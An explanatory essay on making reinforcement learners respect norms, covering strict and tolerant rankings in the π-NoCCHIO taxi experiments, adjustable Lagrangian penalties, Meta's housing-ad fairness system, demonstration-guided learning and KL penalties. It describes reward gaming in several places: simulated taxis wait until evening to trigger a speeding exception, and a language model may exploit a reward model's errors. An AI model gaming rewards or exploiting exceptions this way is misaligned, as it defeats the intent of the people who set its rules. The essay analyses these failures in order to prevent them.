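It matters whether a bolt's designer uses rewards or penalties. If the bolt rewards only orders that follow a shortage, the agent gets more reward by letting the cabinet run low. Suppose instead that the bolt deducts 5 points for a shortage and another 5 for failing to order after one. A full cabinet then scores 0, a shortage followed by an order −5, and a shortage without an order −10, which is the intended ranking.

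### Ranking compliance above reward

A learner can put a norm strictly above reward by keeping a separate estimate for each and consulting the norm's estimate first. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, builds on a design of this kind by Neufeld. It gives each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, a program called an avatar, which supplies arguments about whether a norm applies. π-NoCCHIO then combines the avatars' arguments in a graph like those that ARIA extracts from past decisions.

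Suppose a taxi stops on the road beside a nearly empty car park. The company's avatar attacks the ban on stopping with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The police avatar attacks that argument with another, that there is parking nearby. The ban therefore stands, and the learner receives a violation signal of −1 along with its reward. When two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the parties determines which one prevails.

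From these signals, the learner estimates the future reward and the future violations that will follow each action. Alcaraz gives this example for a taxi near a waiting customer, with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

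Under the strict ranking, the learner keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest reward, which is driving at 50. Stopping has more expected violations, so the learner would reject it even if it earned a million points.

The strict ranking is sensitive to small errors. If the estimates for two equally compliant actions are 0.001 and 0.002 violations, the learner discards the second, even if its reward is much higher. An online learner's estimates always contain errors of this size. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin of the lowest. If three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20, a learner with a margin of 0.3 keeps the first two and takes the second, which has the higher reward.

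The margin applies separately to each decision, so it does not limit the total number of violations. A learner that allows 0.2 extra expected violations at each of ten decisions can accumulate two extra expected violations by the end.

After training, the system can run without the avatars, which saves computing time and keeps each party's arguments private. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to see which norms applied. But if the taxi keeps learning from its passengers, the avatars must stay connected, or it will receive rewards but no violation signals.

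### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested both versions on a grid of 100 squares with roads, pavements and walls. A taxi earned 100 points for collecting and delivering a passenger, and lost one point for each step, or half a point at high speed. Three norms banned driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The last two had exceptions. Training took two million steps.

In the basic environment, the best possible reward without a violation was 79. The trained taxis learned to avoid violations and earned 77. They lost two points because they could not detect exactly when their working day began, so they moved away from the passenger before coming back. In a second environment, the taxi lost no points for time until it had a passenger, and picking one up earned up to 50 points. Both versions reached the maximum of 140.5 with no violations.

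In a third environment, a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception would have applied, and the taxis learned to obey. The fourth offered a short cut over a pavement square. With a margin of one violation, the tolerant taxi committed one by taking the short cut and earned more. The strict taxi did not take it.

These figures come from test runs after training. During training, at least one action in ten was random, and the taxis learned about violations by committing them. An online learner would commit them on real streets. Giving compliance top rank affects which action the learner prefers, while a shield with a correct model can also block a random action. A system can use both, with a shield to prevent the worst outcomes and the ranking to handle the rest.

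### Norm avoidance

In the second environment, the taxis found an unexpected way to earn the maximum reward. The rules allowed speeding when a taxi was running late, which they defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxis therefore waited until evening, collected the passenger and drove fast. The maximum reward is consistent with a trip of nine fast steps, which would lose 4.5 points. The same trip at normal speed would lose nine, so waiting gained the taxi 4.5 points.

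The count of violations was zero because Alcaraz distinguishes violations from non-compliance. A taxi that speeds while an exception applies does not comply with the ban, but it commits no violation. Norm avoidance means triggering an exception in order not to comply. Alcaraz compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. The rules allowed dog walks, but the exception was not meant for that purpose.

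Using an exception is often legitimate, as it was for people who already had a dog. Alcaraz's formal definition excuses non-compliance in two circumstances:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and no compliant route leads to the agent's goal.
- The agent triggered the exception on a compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route to that goal would have left the norm in force.

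As printed, the definition seems to require both, but the test cases treat either one as enough.

To apply the definition, the learner also estimates how likely each action is to trigger an exception. It counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz proposes three rankings that use this information, all of which put avoiding violations first:

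- Lex next minimises non-compliance with norms for which the agent itself triggered the exception, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two steps before reward. It tries to reach as many goals as possible, then minimises non-compliance of every kind.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C, but overlooks non-compliance if the agent triggered the exception on a compliant route to another goal.

Alcaraz tested them on six small problems. In the energy problems, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. In the tram problems, the tram may speed only if it is late. The "reward only" learner ignores norms.

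| Problem | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road blocked, longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Household could draw less in order to buy | Draw the optimal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Household draws less to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
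| Tram could wait for more passengers, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram has a goal of serving a busy stop | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails on the detour because the agent did not cause the blockage, so nothing in Lex favors the longer route. Lex-C corrects this, but it prevents the household from buying energy after sharing. Alcaraz regards buying as legitimate in that case because the household had a separate reason to draw less. He adds that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C.

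When several routes tied under a ranking, Alcaraz recorded the worst of them, which makes the test stricter. But the problems are tiny, each action has only one possible outcome, and he built the problems from the same distinctions as the definition. Lex-O's perfect score shows that it implements the definition, but is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real road.

The two tram problems also show that whether a delay counts as avoidance depends on the designer's list of goals. Waiting for extra passengers is avoidance in the first problem but legitimate in the second, because only the second lists serving them as a goal. If a company listed every profitable activity as a goal, many delays would count as legitimate. The rankings also do not cover cooperation between agents. If two trams delayed each other, each could speed without being responsible for its own delay.

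## Capping violations with penalties that adjust

A shield or a strict ranking suits a norm that allows no violations. Other norms limit how often something may happen, as when parents accept up to five violent films in every hundred. For these norms, a designer can set a penalty for each violation and have a program adjust it until the average rate of violations meets the limit.

### How the price moves

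In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner should earn as much expected reward as it can while its expected violations per round stay at or below a limit, *d*. It doesn't know at the start which policies meet the limit, so it can't simply pick the best of them. The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, merges the two requirements into one quantity:

*L* = expected reward − λ × (expected violations − *d*)

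Here λ is the penalty multiplier, the amount deducted from the reward for each violation. For any given λ, the learner looks for the policy with the highest *L*. Since the term λ × *d* is the same for every policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalties included in the reward.

The program that sets the price works in the opposite direction and tries to make *L* as small as possible. Raising λ by one lowers *L* by the amount that expected violations exceed *d*. If violations are under the limit, lowering λ reduces *L*. After each round, the program therefore moves λ in proportion to the difference:

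λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violations − *d*))

"Violations" is the number of violations in the latest round. The step size, η, determines how much the penalty changes each round. The maximum keeps the penalty from falling below zero, since a negative penalty would reward the learner for breaking the norm.

Dividing the learner's score by 1 + λ does not change its choices. It gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and violations the rest, so the multiplier λ works like a reward weight, σ, that the program resets after every round. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rescaling because a large λ can make training unstable.

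### A worked example

Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action always earns 3 and always breaks the norm. The limit is 0.1 violations per round, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. The learner starts with the correct reward for each action, and it takes the safe action if the scores tie. The risky action scores 3 − λ, so the learner takes it while λ is below 2.

| Round | λ before | Score of risky action | Choice | λ after |
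|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | Risky | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.55 | Risky | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.10 | Risky | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 1.65 | Risky | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.20 | Risky | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 0.75 | Safe | 2.20 |
| 11 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Safe | 1.95 |
| 12 | 1.95 | 1.05 | Risky | 2.40 |

Each violation adds 0.45 to λ and each safe round subtracts 0.05. After five violations, λ is high enough to stop the learner, but six safe rounds bring it back under 2 and the learner commits another violation. From then on, it commits one violation in every ten rounds. It has committed 14 violations after 100 rounds, 104 after 1,000 and 1,004 after 10,000, so its average violation rate approaches the limit from above.

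The excess stays small because λ tracks it. In this example, λ always equals η times the number of violations beyond the allowance so far. It never rises above 2.4, so the excess never exceeds 4.8 violations. λ stays bounded only because a safe action is always available. If every action broke the norm, λ would rise forever without affecting the violations.

A smaller step size lengthens the first burst. With η at 0.05, the learner commits 45 violations before it stops. A large η shortens the burst here, but when violations occur partly by chance, it also makes the penalty jump after each chance violation. Starting λ at 2 would avoid the burst, but the designer would need to know in advance how much reward the violation earns.

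An adjustable penalty has an advantage over a fixed one when rewards change. If the reward for the risky action rose to 6, a fixed penalty of 2.5 would no longer deter the learner. After six or seven more violations in a row, the adjustable penalty would climb to 5 and restore the average.

The learner also gains nothing by staying below the limit. Never breaking the norm earns an average of 1 per round, and breaking it once in ten rounds earns an average of 1.2, so the best policy breaks the norm as often as the limit allows. Parents who set a limit of five violent films in a hundred, hoping for fewer, should expect about five if their child likes violent films.

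### Why this does not enforce a prohibition

A designer might try to express an absolute prohibition by setting *d* to zero. In the example, each violation then adds 0.5 to λ, and the learner stops after four. Safe rounds no longer lower λ, so the learner doesn't start violating again unless the risky action's reward grows. But λ gets high enough only after four violations, and if the reward later rose to 6, six more would occur before the learner stopped again.

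With a limit of zero, accidents also have a permanent effect. Suppose a learner commits 400 violations over the years through bad luck. These raise λ by 200, so an action with a 1 per cent chance of a violation carries an expected penalty of at least 2. The learner would give up actions that most people consider safe enough.

*TraCeS* (2025) describes such methods as aiming for eventual compliance, without guaranteeing zero violations during training. It treats techniques with stronger guarantees during training, such as filters on unsafe actions, as complementary to its own method. A filter like this would have to enforce any absolute prohibition.

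The penalty also depends on people reporting violations after release. If parents notice only half of the violent films, the program will hold the reported rate at the limit while the real rate is twice as high. If they stop reporting, the program will record no violations and λ will fall to zero. In the example, this would take at most 48 rounds, after which the learner would choose the risky action every time.

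*TraCeS* reduces the reporting work by having the teacher, a person or an automated monitor, accept or reject a whole sequence of actions. The method then estimates which steps were responsible for the verdict. Parents could judge an evening's viewing as a whole instead of every film. The method still assumes that the teacher applies a reasonably consistent standard.

### Violations while the price settles

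Real learners must estimate their rewards and violations, and their policies change slowly, so the bursts can last much longer than in the example. Zhang and colleagues trace this to λ adding up past violations, so that it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit and stays high for a while after the policy has improved.

They compare three ways to set the penalty. The plain multiplier uses the update above. PID control, which Adam Stooke and co-authors introduced for this purpose in 2020, also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. The new method, ADRC, keeps a running estimate of unexplained changes in the violations and adjusts the penalty to offset them. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the learner's current level of violations and tightens gradually.

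Zhang and colleagues tested the three on simulated robots, using four standard learning algorithms. In these tasks, unsafe behaviour adds to a cost that the learner must keep under a limit. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the limit:

| Task and learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID control | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
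| CarPush, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |

ADRC spent the smallest share of training above the limit in every row, but that share was still at least 29 per cent. Its advantage over the plain multiplier ranged from 4 to 50 per cent. The paper's headline claim of up to a 74 per cent reduction matches the most favourable setting in a separate test, where the share fell from 79 per cent with PID control to 20 per cent with ADRC.

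The gradual target accounts for much of the improvement. In one test with PPO, the cost exceeded the limit for 33 per cent of training with the full method and 65 per cent without the gradual target. Tolerating an excess at the beginning therefore reduced the total time over the limit. An operator who faces a legal limit from the first day may not have this option.

After training, policies still exceeded the limit, but less often. In a swimming task, policies trained with PID control exceeded it in 28 per cent of cases with PPO and 38 per cent with TRPO, compared with 14 and 12 per cent for those trained with ADRC. An online learner has no separate training period, so the higher figures in the table are a better guide to what its users would experience, although results from simulated robots are weak evidence of the exact rates elsewhere.

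Other remedies change the penalty, such as an augmented multiplier, which adds a further penalty to push the policy more strongly toward compliance. In the experiments reported in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), this version kept λ steadier and reached the limit faster than the standard multiplier. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that methods with formal safety guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a policy that already meets the constraint when learning begins.

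### Bandits with a baseline or a budget

A contextual bandit makes each choice separately, so it can have stronger guarantees than a learner that has to plan ahead. But existing methods protect different quantities, and only some of them limit violations.

A conservative bandit guarantees that the learner's total reward never falls far below what a trusted baseline policy would have earned. Daulton and colleagues adapted the 2017 version by Abbas Kazerouni and co-authors for their comparison. In that version, the learner tries a promising option only if its total reward would, with high probability, still meet this standard even if the option did badly. Otherwise it takes the baseline's choice.

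Suppose the baseline always earns 1 per round, an untested option could earn as little as 0, and the learner must keep its total at or above 90 per cent of the baseline's. After nine rounds of using the baseline, the learner has earned 9. If it then tries the new option and earns nothing, it still has 9 after ten rounds, which is exactly 90 per cent of the baseline's 10, so the limit allows one trial. The total number of trials allowed grows as the learner continues.

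This protects the people who depend on the reward, but it doesn't enforce a norm that the reward leaves out. If a family's usual films are the baseline and ratings are the reward, a horror film that the child loves meets the standard. The designer would have to apply the standard to a measure of suitability instead, and the learner would then need feedback on suitability after each film.

A budgeted bandit has a fixed total to spend, such as an advertising budget, and each action may use some of it. Daulton and colleagues describe two versions from 2014, both with proofs that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. One, by Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and co-authors, also uses adjustable penalties, but updates them by multiplying instead of adding. If parents allowed 50 violent films a year, a designer could treat each film as a unit of the budget. The guarantee would then cover only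 the year's total, so a single month could still include 20.

Both versions assume the learner knows the constraint in advance. Daulton and colleagues could not assume this for video uploads, because the reliability of the existing policy varied with the phone and the connection. Their algorithm, which sets a minimum standard for every upload, has no proven guarantee. They expect it to learn the standard accurately if reward and reliability are correlated, but leave the proof to later work. In their simulations, it broke the standard slightly more often in early rounds than the two conservative algorithms did.

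A minimum standard also doesn't draw the learner toward the limit as an adjustable penalty does. The loosest standard in the simulations let an option score up to 10 per cent below the baseline on the protected measure, but the final policy scored 22 per cent above the baseline on average. It chose the best single option that met the standard, and mixing in worse ones to use up the allowance would have gained nothing.

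Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that if the existing policy already serves some people badly, a rule that forbids making things much worse than this baseline will preserve the inequality.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

Some norms govern how a system divides its choices among groups. *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback* (Schumann, Lang et al., 2022) reviews bandits that must select each option at a minimum rate, and others whose choices must match a distribution set by a fairness measure. Meta has used a related approach on a large scale.

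In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on these characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements. The two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees a housing advertisement while it is running.

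It is needed because of the way Meta selects an audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta holds an auction whenever it can show somebody an advertisement. Each advertisement's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a quality score. If the system estimates that one group is more likely to click, that group will see more of the advertisement, even if the advertiser chose a balanced audience.

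The settlement measures the result by comparing two sets of shares. The first is each group's share of all the advertisements that people who fit the advertiser's criteria saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The second is each group's share of the views of this advertisement. The "variance", which is unrelated to the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences.

| Group | Share of eligible audience's views | Share of this advertisement's views | Difference |
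|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In this invented case, the differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10 per cent. Moving a tenth of the views between groups would make the shares equal. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal area.

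Once a housing advertisement is running, the system repeats four steps:

1. Measure each group's share of the views so far, with random noise to protect privacy.
2. Compare these shares with those of the eligible audience.
3. When somebody could see the advertisement, use a trained model to decide whether to raise or lower the bid for that person.
4. Run the auction with the adjusted bid.

The model receives a numerical summary of the person, without their race or sex, and picks the adjustment most likely to reduce the variance. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2, a 3 per cent chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02, which give it a total of 0.08, and a rival has 0.085. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the housing advertisement's total to 0.092, so it wins. Like λ, this multiplier responds to a measured departure from the norm, but a trained model picks its direction.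 Few other details of how Meta sets it are public.

### The agreed limits and the official findings

The settlement sets a minimum percentage of advertisements whose variance must be at or below 10 per cent, and another minimum for 5 per cent, so some advertisements may exceed these limits. The Justice Department announced these targets in January 2023, along with court oversight until 27 June 2026. The targets became stricter in stages, much like the gradual target in ADRC.

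Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays, checks Meta's results for each four-month period. Meta proposed the firm and the department approved it. The table shows the percentage of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views that met each limit. The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its later reports with the same title, published in March and October 2024.

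| Limit on variance | First target | January–April 2023 | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |

Meta met every target in these periods, and Guidehouse also confirmed compliance for January to April 2024. Some margins were narrow at first. In late 2023, 81.3 per cent of advertisements with at least 300 views met the 10 per cent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 per cent.

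Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied and got the same results. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves, so Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process. In 30 runs with the same underlying views, the privacy noise made one advertisement's measured variance range from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent. On average the noise raised the measured variance, so it probably made Meta's compliance look worse than it was. It could also lead the system to adjust bids for an advertisement that was already balanced.

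Guidehouse's tests also showed that about a quarter of the samples Meta used in late 2023 to describe eligible audiences contained fewer people than Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated the results and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, they used advertisements for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services instead. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20. The two copies went to separate but similar audiences so that they would not bid against each other.

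They completed 36 pairs, 18 measuring race and 18 measuring sex. Without the system, the variance for race was above 10 per cent in all 18 cases. With it, all 18 were below 10 per cent and 15 were below 5 per cent. For sex, 15 of the 18 were already below 5 per cent without the system.

The size of this improvement is less certain than the counts suggest. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible audience's true shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements run with the system on. Delivery of those advertisements will tend to be close to their own average, even if that average differs from the true shares. The test does show that the system made delivery much more consistent across advertisements.

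The targets also seem to matter. Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets, and the system corrected much less there. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 55 to 60 per cent with an employment or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label.

### Whether meeting the limits met the purpose

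Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the first compliance finding as a step toward fairness and equity in the company's advertising system. The settlement's limits cover only part of that aim, because they concern how views are divided among groups, while people looking for a home benefit from seeing an advertisement at all.

Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which an algorithm shows an advertisement for a home once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex has half the views, so the variance is zero for a balanced audience, even though only one woman has seen the advertisement. They recommend counting the people reached instead of the views.

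A limit on the gap also permits levelling down, in which the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 men and 400 women from an evenly divided audience. Reaching 500 of each would close the gap, but so would reaching 400 of each. In the paired tests, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached by 9.8 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups in the comparison saw it less.

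The settlement also counts every advertisement equally, whatever the size of its audience, so those that miss its limits could account for most of the views. Imana and colleagues illustrated this risk with nearly 33,000 political advertisements because they had no comparable data on housing. If the 19 per cent allowed to miss the limit for race were the largest ones, they would account for 79 per cent of all views. The researchers don't claim that Meta concentrates its misses in this way. Guidehouse's figures show no sign of it at a coarse level, since advertisements with more than 1,000 views met the limits slightly more often than the wider set that began at 300. But the figures don't separate out the very largest advertisements.

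Meta therefore met the limits it agreed to, and the outside test supports its claim that it made the audiences for housing ads more balanced. The evidence doesn't show that more people in the disadvantaged groups learned about housing, and it suggests that a given budget reached fewer people overall. Small tests with other products can't establish how large any such reduction is for real housing campaigns.

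Imana and colleagues suggest also requiring that the number of views not fall. In a constrained learner, this would be a second limit with its own multiplier. They also tried dividing each $20 budget equally among four groups, defined by race and sex, and running a separate campaign for each. In most of their 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost, although equal budgets don't guarantee equal views. The settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers use targeting options related to protected characteristics, so it would have to divide the budgets itself, using its own estimates of race.

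## Steering exploration toward demonstrated behaviour

An adjustable penalty starts to rise only after the learner has broken the norm. Demonstrations can help earlier, because they narrow what the learner tries. A film recommender that starts from films parents have chosen will try fewer films that no parent would pick.

### The cost of exploring at random

Without examples, a learner has to act more or less at random until an action earns a reward. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from DeepMind, considers an untrained agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A person rating the agent would watch about 1,000 attempts before seeing a success and would rate all the failures the same, so the agent could learn almost nothing from those ratings.

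Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, note that reinforcement learning typically performs very poorly for millions of steps before it finds a good policy. This is acceptable in an accurate simulator. Many real systems don't have one, but they often have records of how a person or an older program ran them.

Random exploration after deployment can also be illegal, as it would be if Alcaraz's simulated taxis drove on real streets. Even a taxi that makes one decision a second and chooses only 1% of its actions at random takes 36 random actions an hour.

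Demonstrations can help a learner find rewards sooner, and they can keep it away from actions that the demonstrators avoided. The same algorithms serve both purposes. Once the learner performs better than its demonstrators, it no longer needs the demonstrations to speed up learning, but it still needs them if they also convey a norm.

### Filling the memory with demonstrations

In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates each action's value, which is the reward the action should bring now and later. The learner stores its experience in a memory and keeps drawing samples from it to correct the estimates. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to put them in this memory:

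1. Record the situation, action, reward and next situation at each step of the demonstrations.
2. Load these records into the memory before the learner acts.
3. Let the learner act and add its own records.
4. Draw samples from the memory, and move each estimate toward the reward received plus the highest estimated value in the next situation.

The weakness is in step 4. Suppose the demonstrators always stopped at a school crossing, and the network correctly gives stopping a value of 50. Because nobody drove on, the records contain nothing to correct the network's estimate for driving on, which might be 60 by accident. The learner will then drive on at its first opportunity. The mistaken 60 also raises the estimated value of every action that leads to the crossing.

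Hester and colleagues tested two earlier methods that store demonstrations in the learner's memory, using the video games Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. One method filled the memory with demonstrations at the start and let new experience replace them, while the other kept them and mixed them into every sample. Both did worse than a method that also trained the network to imitate the demonstrations.

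### Adding an imitation term

Deep Q-learning from demonstrations adds an error whenever the demonstrated action's value doesn't exceed every other action's value by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5, driving on has a value of 60, and stopping, the demonstrated action, has a value of 50. The error is then 60 + 5 − 50 = 15. Training reduces this error until the value of stopping is at least 5 higher than that of driving on.

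The learner first trains for 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. It then begins to act, and learns from both its own experience and the demonstrations, which it never deletes. The imitation term applies only to the demonstrated steps.

Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games. A person played each game three to twelve times, which gave between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. Over the first million steps, the method outscored a strong version of deep Q-learning without demonstrations in 41 of the games. That version took 83 million steps on average to catch up. This is strong evidence that demonstrations speed up learning, although both learners still took one action in every hundred at random.

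The imitation term is a weak safeguard for a norm. It has no direct effect in situations that no demonstrator met, and elsewhere a designer who sees the learner outperforming its demonstrators may reduce the term's weight. Suppose the term lowers a forbidden film's score by 1 point, and the child's ratings put that film 0.4 points ahead of the alternatives. If the designer halves the term every month, it subtracts 0.5 points after one month and 0.25 after two, at which point the recommender starts choosing the film.

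Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a 2018 method by Ashvin Nair and co-authors that ignores a demonstration when the learner expects to do better than the demonstrator did. This is sensible if the demonstrator was clumsy. But when following a norm reduces reward, the method would first discard the demonstrations that show the norm, because the demonstrator gave up reward in them. Carey also warns that algorithms that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of imitation and reward can do arbitrarily badly when the reward is wrong. If the error is large enough, they will choose an action that no demonstrator took.

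### Letting a guide policy act first

A designer might instead train a policy to imitate the demonstrations and let the learner continue from there. But the learner can lose the skill it started with, as Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) show in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a learner a moderately good policy but an untrained network for estimating values, and the network's poor estimates misdirected the updates.

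In their own method, the imitated policy is a fixed guide that acts first in every attempt:

1. Let the guide act for almost the whole task, and let the learner finish it.
2. Train the learner on the results.
3. When guide and learner together reach a set level of performance, shorten the guide's part.
4. Repeat until the learner performs the whole task alone.

Suppose a taxi passes 20 junctions with two possible turns at each, and only one sequence of turns earns a reward. Random turns succeed about once in a million attempts. If the guide drives to the last junction, the learner needs two attempts on average to find the right turn. The learner then starts one junction earlier, where it again has only one new turn to find. Working back to the first junction this way takes about 40 attempts in all. Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the guide has to visit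 the right situations but doesn't need to take the right actions there.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that learned to grasp objects from camera images. The easier task was to lift any object, and the harder one was to lift a particular object. The table gives success rates in per cent after up to 100,000 steps of practice. The last two columns use the same learning algorithm, the first with demonstrations in its memory and the second with a guide.

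| Task | Demonstrations | Imitation only | Filled memory | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 19 | 0 | 91 |
| Any object | 200 | 23 | 92 | 92 |
| Any object | 2,000 | 40 | 92 | 93 |
| Any object | 20,000 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| Particular object | 20 | 5 | 29 | 54 |
| Particular object | 200 | 16 | 44 | 52 |
| Particular object | 2,000 | 30 | 15 | 52 |
| Particular object | 20,000 | 48 | 27 | 55 |

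The guide helped most when there were few demonstrations. The results for a filled memory on the harder task varied a lot between runs, so their ranking means little. Choosing the hand-over point at random in each attempt gave similar final results, which suggests most of the benefit comes from starting in good situations and little from the gradual schedule.

A guide can also hinder a learner. In a simulated door-opening task with 100,000 steps of recorded data, a strong existing method scored 50.2 alone and 28.5 with a guide. Uchendu and colleagues add that a guide that stands still in a maze would keep the learner from exploring until the handover was complete, and that the learner can pick up any biases the guide has.

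For a norm, the schedule for reducing the guide's role matters more. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a guide which acts for nearly the whole task leaves the learner little to explore. A taxi with such a guide would make random moves only on the last stretch of each trip, which is safer unless that stretch passes a school. This protection shrinks as the guide's part is shortened, until the guide does nothing. Usually, only reward determines when to shorten the guide's part. A designer who wanted to protect a norm could also require a run of trips without violations.

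### Penalising distance from a base policy

The fourth method keeps a permanent link to the demonstrations. The designer trains a base policy, usually by imitation, and the learner then maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the KL divergence, take each action's probability under the learner's policy, divide it by the probability under the base policy, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the actions that the learner takes. An action that the base policy almost never takes is therefore expensive.

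The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it step by step. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the objective. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) to be the same for every action, and solving for the new probability gives the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, in which the base policy is the starting belief and the reward is new evidence.

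Suppose the base policy shows a cartoon 99 per cent of the time and a horror film 1 per cent of the time, because the parents once picked one by mistake. The child's ratings give the cartoon a reward of 0.5 and the horror film 0.9. The formula gives:

| β | Chance of the horror film | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.89 |

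A large β keeps the learner so close to the base policy that it gains almost nothing from the ratings, while a small β lets the reward determine its actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula can multiply an action's probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call this kind of constraint a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, even though it means giving up the best ones. But they prove that it can fail when the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do.

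### The KL penalty in current language-model training

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The base policy is often a model that has learned to imitate example answers. Whether developers keep the penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically keep the penalty when the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, because a model that maximised this reward alone could exploit the second model's errors.

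Many developers weaken or drop the penalty when a program checks whether an answer is correct, as with mathematics. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that the training algorithm DAPO removes it and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a β of only 0.001. When β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base policy, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so the model can forget what it could do before.

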